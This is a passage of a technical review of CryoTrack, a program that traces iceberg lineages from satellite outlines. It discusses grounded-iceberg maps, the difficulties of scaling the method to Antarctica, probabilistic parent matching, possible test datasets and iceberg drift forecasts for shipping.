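In *Grounded icebergs around Antarctica*, Jiao, Fraser and colleagues (2026) mapped 39,619 stationary icebergs using 274 Sentinel-1 images from late February to early April 2025. Their detector is a U-net, a relative of the network that outlined giant icebergs, and its first half had already been trained to find patterns in ordinary photographs. The team trained the detector on 618 small image squares with hand-drawn outlines. A second program compared images of the same place taken at least 12 days apart and kept icebergs whose centres had moved no more than ten pixels, which is 400 metres in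 most of the images.

The team identified 50,448 candidate grounded icebergs. They removed 10,829, some because the water was more than 1,000 metres deep, too deep for an iceberg to touch the bottom. Sea ice attached to the coast can also hold a floating iceberg still, so the team chose a season when this ice covered less than half its usual area. They were highly confident that an iceberg was aground only if it lay entirely outside the attached ice. They report that 67.4 percent of the remaining candidates met this condition, but their count of 27,634 is 69.7 percent.

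The detector's F1 score, measured by pixel, averaged 0.91 over twelve monthly images of one area 50 kilometres square. It was 0.94 for icebergs of at least 1 square kilometre and 0.86 for smaller ones. In December, when the ice surface melts, the score fell to 0.85 and the detector missed a quarter of the iceberg pixels. The score was only 0.61 on two images that recorded just the horizontally polarised echo, and about half of the pixels the detector marked as iceberg in those images were something else. The check for stationary icebergs removed most of these false icebergs because they soon moved or vanished, but a program that follows drifting icebergs could not use that check.

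The smallest icebergs on the map cover 0.016 square kilometres, or ten pixels, which is enough to count an iceberg but hardly enough to show its shape. The map has no icebergs larger than 100 square kilometres, because the team trained the detector mainly on smaller ones. CryoTrack traces these large icebergs best, so it would be missing them if it relied on this map.

| Source of outlines | Waters and dates | Smallest iceberg (km²) | Main obstacle for CryoTrack |
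|---|---|---|---|
| BAS detector | Off Thwaites Glacier, eight dates in 2019 and 2020 | About 0.1 | Four to ten weeks between images |
| Chen and colleagues | South of 55° S, every October from 2018 to 2023 | 0.04 | A year between maps |
| Jiao and colleagues | Antarctic coast, early 2025 | 0.016 | Only stationary icebergs |

Any of these teams could run its detector on more dates, because Sentinel-1 has covered the Antarctic since 2014. Researchers could also use the map of stationary icebergs to leave those icebergs out of CryoTrack's estimate of the typical drift, since thousands of them would make the estimate too slow.

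### Ice shelf fronts and the edges of the study area

In the Greenland test, CryoTrack could not recognise when an iceberg had come straight from the glacier. Evans and colleagues propose giving the program the outline of the glacier front as another possible parent. When an iceberg calves, the front retreats and leaves a gap, and the program could try to fit the new iceberg into that gap.

Using the tool in Antarctica and for shipping would require an up-to-date outline of the calving front for every date. A dataset by Qi and colleagues could help to check the Antarctic results. According to Chen and colleagues, it gives the date, area and thickness of icebergs that calved from Antarctic ice shelves between 2005 and 2020.

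A long ice shelf front would also need different treatment from an iceberg. On a front 500 kilometres long, the program's 256 points would be about 2 kilometres apart, too far to show the edge of most new icebergs. The program would probably have to divide the front into sections.

The paper's second referee doubted that the idea would work anywhere but at floating ice tongues that produce large icebergs. The team's reply is in the same document as *Response to Anonymous Reviewer #1*. In it, they concede that this may be true with images as coarse and infrequent as those behind the CI2D3 Database. For a glacier that often sheds small icebergs, they suggest sharper and more frequent images, for example from a radar on land or on a ship in the fjord, and expect the method to work there "with some tuning". That could suit a study of one Greenland fjord, but putting a radar beside every glacier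 isn't feasible. The doubt matters less in Antarctica, where large icebergs carry most of the ice.

CryoTrack also cannot detect when an iceberg drifts into or out of the study area. Btrack, the cell tracker it uses, normally checks for this near the edge of an image, but that step relies on predicted motion, which the team had turned off. A map of the whole Southern Ocean would partly solve the problem because it has no eastern or western edge, so icebergs could leave only to the north, where few last long.

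### Images taken at different times

The timing of the images is a bigger problem in a larger study area. CryoTrack waits six time steps for a missing iceberg, and every date with an outline anywhere in the area counts as one of those steps.

Suppose satellites photograph part of the Antarctic coast every day but return to each place only every 12 days, the usual interval between the images that Jiao and colleagues compared. An iceberg would then reappear after 12 steps, but CryoTrack's limit is six, so it would already have ended the tracklet. The program would lose every iceberg between sightings, even if none had changed shape. In practice neighbouring images overlap, so satellites photograph many places more often, but the six-step limit would clearly not work.

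Raising the limit would help but would also produce more false matches. It would be better to count real days and ignore dates when no image covered the iceberg's likely position. CryoTrack would then need the area covered by each image, as well as the outlines and dates it uses now. Evans and colleagues say that larger areas need "a more sophisticated schema", but do not propose one. They point out that other fields have the same problem and suggest working on it together.

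### Weighing all the explanations

CryoTrack currently accepts the parent that fits best, even if a completely different explanation is more likely. Evans and colleagues plan to have it compare all possible explanations instead, using both fit and location.

In a hypothetical example, a new iceberg appears close to a glacier front, and its shape fits reasonably well inside an older iceberg nearby. The program first gives each possible origin a probability based only on location, then multiplies it by a score for how well the shapes fit. An iceberg from outside the study area has no parent outline to fit, so that origin gets a standard score of 0.3.

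| Where the iceberg came from | Probability from location | Score for fit | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older iceberg | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 24% |
| The glacier front | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Outside the study area | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6% |

The current program would link the new iceberg to the older one, which is the slightly better fit, while the revised program would link it to the glacier. The revised program could also report the 70 percent, so researchers could leave out doubtful links or give them less weight. This would answer a referee's complaint that the paper contains little about uncertainty. The revision would not help where the true parent and child share no recognisable edge, which is probably one reason CryoTrack misses so many links.

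The team also mentions training a neural network to match the icebergs. They name Trackastra, a recent cell tracker that learns from examples which objects belong together. To try it, they would need the radar images used to make the CI2D3 outlines, but they did not have those images.

### Whether larger icebergs are easier

Evans and colleagues expect CryoTrack to do well on the named Antarctic icebergs because these are large. They write that most cover about 10¹⁰ square metres and that B-15 covered about 10¹¹.

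Both figures are too high. B-15 covered about 11,000 square kilometres, which is 1.1 × 10¹⁰ square metres rather than 10¹¹. Most named icebergs must be much smaller than B-15, because all the icebergs that Chen and colleagues mapped in the Southern Ocean cover about 45,000 square kilometres in an average year, or about four times B-15's area. An iceberg can be named if it covers at least 69 square kilometres.

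The team's argument still holds after the correction, but less strongly. CryoTrack correctly identified the source of the vast majority of Greenland icebergs larger than 10 square kilometres, and named Antarctic icebergs are larger than that. But the test included very few icebergs larger than 100 square kilometres and none larger than 1,000, since Petermann's two largest calvings released only about 302 and 150 square kilometres of ice.

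Giant icebergs may also cause problems for CryoTrack. A-68 was about 175 kilometres long, so its edge measured at least 350 kilometres. With 256 points along the edge, each ten-point stretch would be at least 12 kilometres long. A-68C covered about 175 square kilometres, and if it were square, its ten-point stretches would be only about 2 kilometres long. CryoTrack would have the same trouble with A-68C as with small pieces in Greenland, even though A-68C was large enough to get a name.

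Spacing the points evenly, say every 100 metres, would solve this but take more computing. A-68 would need about 3,500 points and A-68C about 530, so the program would make 1.9 million comparisons for this one pair instead of 65,000. The team gave the size of Antarctic icebergs as one reason for not using even spacing.

CryoTrack's search for parent icebergs may also need to change. For a parent last seen one step earlier, it searches within about 12 kilometres of where it estimates the child started. A piece from one end of A-68 would have started about 80 kilometres from the parent's middle, so if the program measures to the middle, it would rule out the true parent before comparing any edges. The paper does not specify whether CryoTrack measures to the middle or to the nearest part of the iceberg.

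### Antarctic breakups to test it on

To measure any of this, researchers need Antarctic icebergs with known parents. The most promising source is *Fragmentation Patterns of Antarctic Icebergs in Sea Ice* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports 407 breakups near the Antarctic coast in Sentinel-1 images from August to October 2019. The icebergs that broke ranged from 0.01 to 5,591 square kilometres, so they include far larger parents than the Greenland test did.

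The rate of breakup depended strongly on the surrounding ice. About 0.5 percent of icebergs in sea ice attached to the coast, or in the dense mixture of ice in front of glaciers, broke up each month. Among icebergs larger than 10 square kilometres that were moving and turning in drifting sea ice, more than 15 percent did. Guan and colleagues attribute the winter breakups mainly to waves below the surface, currents and collisions. If the higher rate lasted all year, each of these larger icebergs would break nearly twice on average, so a tracker that could not link pieces to their parents would soon be unable to trace them back to the original iceberg.

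The record is limited as a test set because three months is too short for lineages of many generations, and it covers only winter and early spring, when sea ice surrounds the icebergs. The referee who suggested using it did not know whether Guan and colleagues had made their data public. If the outlines are available, they would allow a fairer test than the Greenland test, because the CryoTrack team did not use them to choose the program's settings. Chen and colleagues also mapped icebergs in October 2019, and several researchers worked on both projects, so it may be possible to combine the two.

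### From past tracks to forecasts for ships

Evans and colleagues say CryoTrack could help ships avoid icebergs. But it only works out where icebergs have been, so captains would also need a forecast of where they will drift over the next day.

A forecast can start from the iceberg's latest position and calculate its drift from predicted winds and currents. This works better than assuming that the iceberg will keep moving as it did before, because the weather can change. In a wind of 10 metres a second, a small iceberg drifts about 17 kilometres a day. If the wind reverses, a forecast based on the previous day's track will be wrong by about 35 kilometres after one day. Forecasters can still use the past track to check their model, by comparing it with what the model would have predicted.

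ACCIBERG, a European Union project led by the Nansen Environmental and Remote Sensing Center in Norway, is developing such forecasts for the Arctic with a program called OpenBerg. According to ACCIBERG's *Project Newsletter* (2026), users can run OpenBerg on the European Digital Twin of the Ocean, an online platform for ocean data and models. They select an iceberg that was detected automatically on a radar image, and OpenBerg calculates its likely path.

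To check the forecasts, volunteers put GPS trackers on icebergs around Greenland. In September 2025 the crew of a French tour operator placed a tracker called Juliette on a large tabular iceberg in Melville Bay, northwest Greenland. The tracker recorded the iceberg's journey along the coast and out into Baffin Bay. By August 2026 the project was using OpenBerg to follow a huge iceberg off Greenland. The project is nearing its end, and its organisers want the European Union's Copernicus service, which provides ocean and climate data, to take over the forecasts.

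GPS trackers could also establish with certainty whether two sightings show the same iceberg, which CryoTrack's test could not. If radar images caught Juliette's iceberg several times, the tracker would show whether CryoTrack had linked the right outlines. The tracker would be less useful after a breakup, because it stays on one piece. Such checks would be harder to arrange in the Southern Ocean, where The Arctic Institute says on-site observations are scarce.

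Lineages could add to these forecasts when an iceberg breaks up, because the parent's forecast no longer applies and each piece needs its own. Forecasters could use a piece's link to its parent to work out roughly when and where it began to drift separately. They could also estimate the piece's thickness, if someone had measured the parent's. Thickness affects how strongly currents push an iceberg and whether it will run aground. And if the known pieces are together much smaller than the parent, forecasters could warn ships that others may be nearby.

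A live service would have less information than CryoTrack had in its test. CryoTrack estimated the typical drift from all six years of outlines, including those recorded after each breakup. In live use it would have to rely on earlier observations, and operators would often have to identify a piece before the next month's images could confirm what had happened to it.

Many dangerous icebergs are also too small for CryoTrack. The International Ice Patrol had trouble finding icebergs less than 20 metres long, which is half the width of a pixel in the Sentinel-1 images that BAS used. CryoTrack could show that a large iceberg upstream was breaking up, but ships would still need radar and lookouts to find the smallest pieces.
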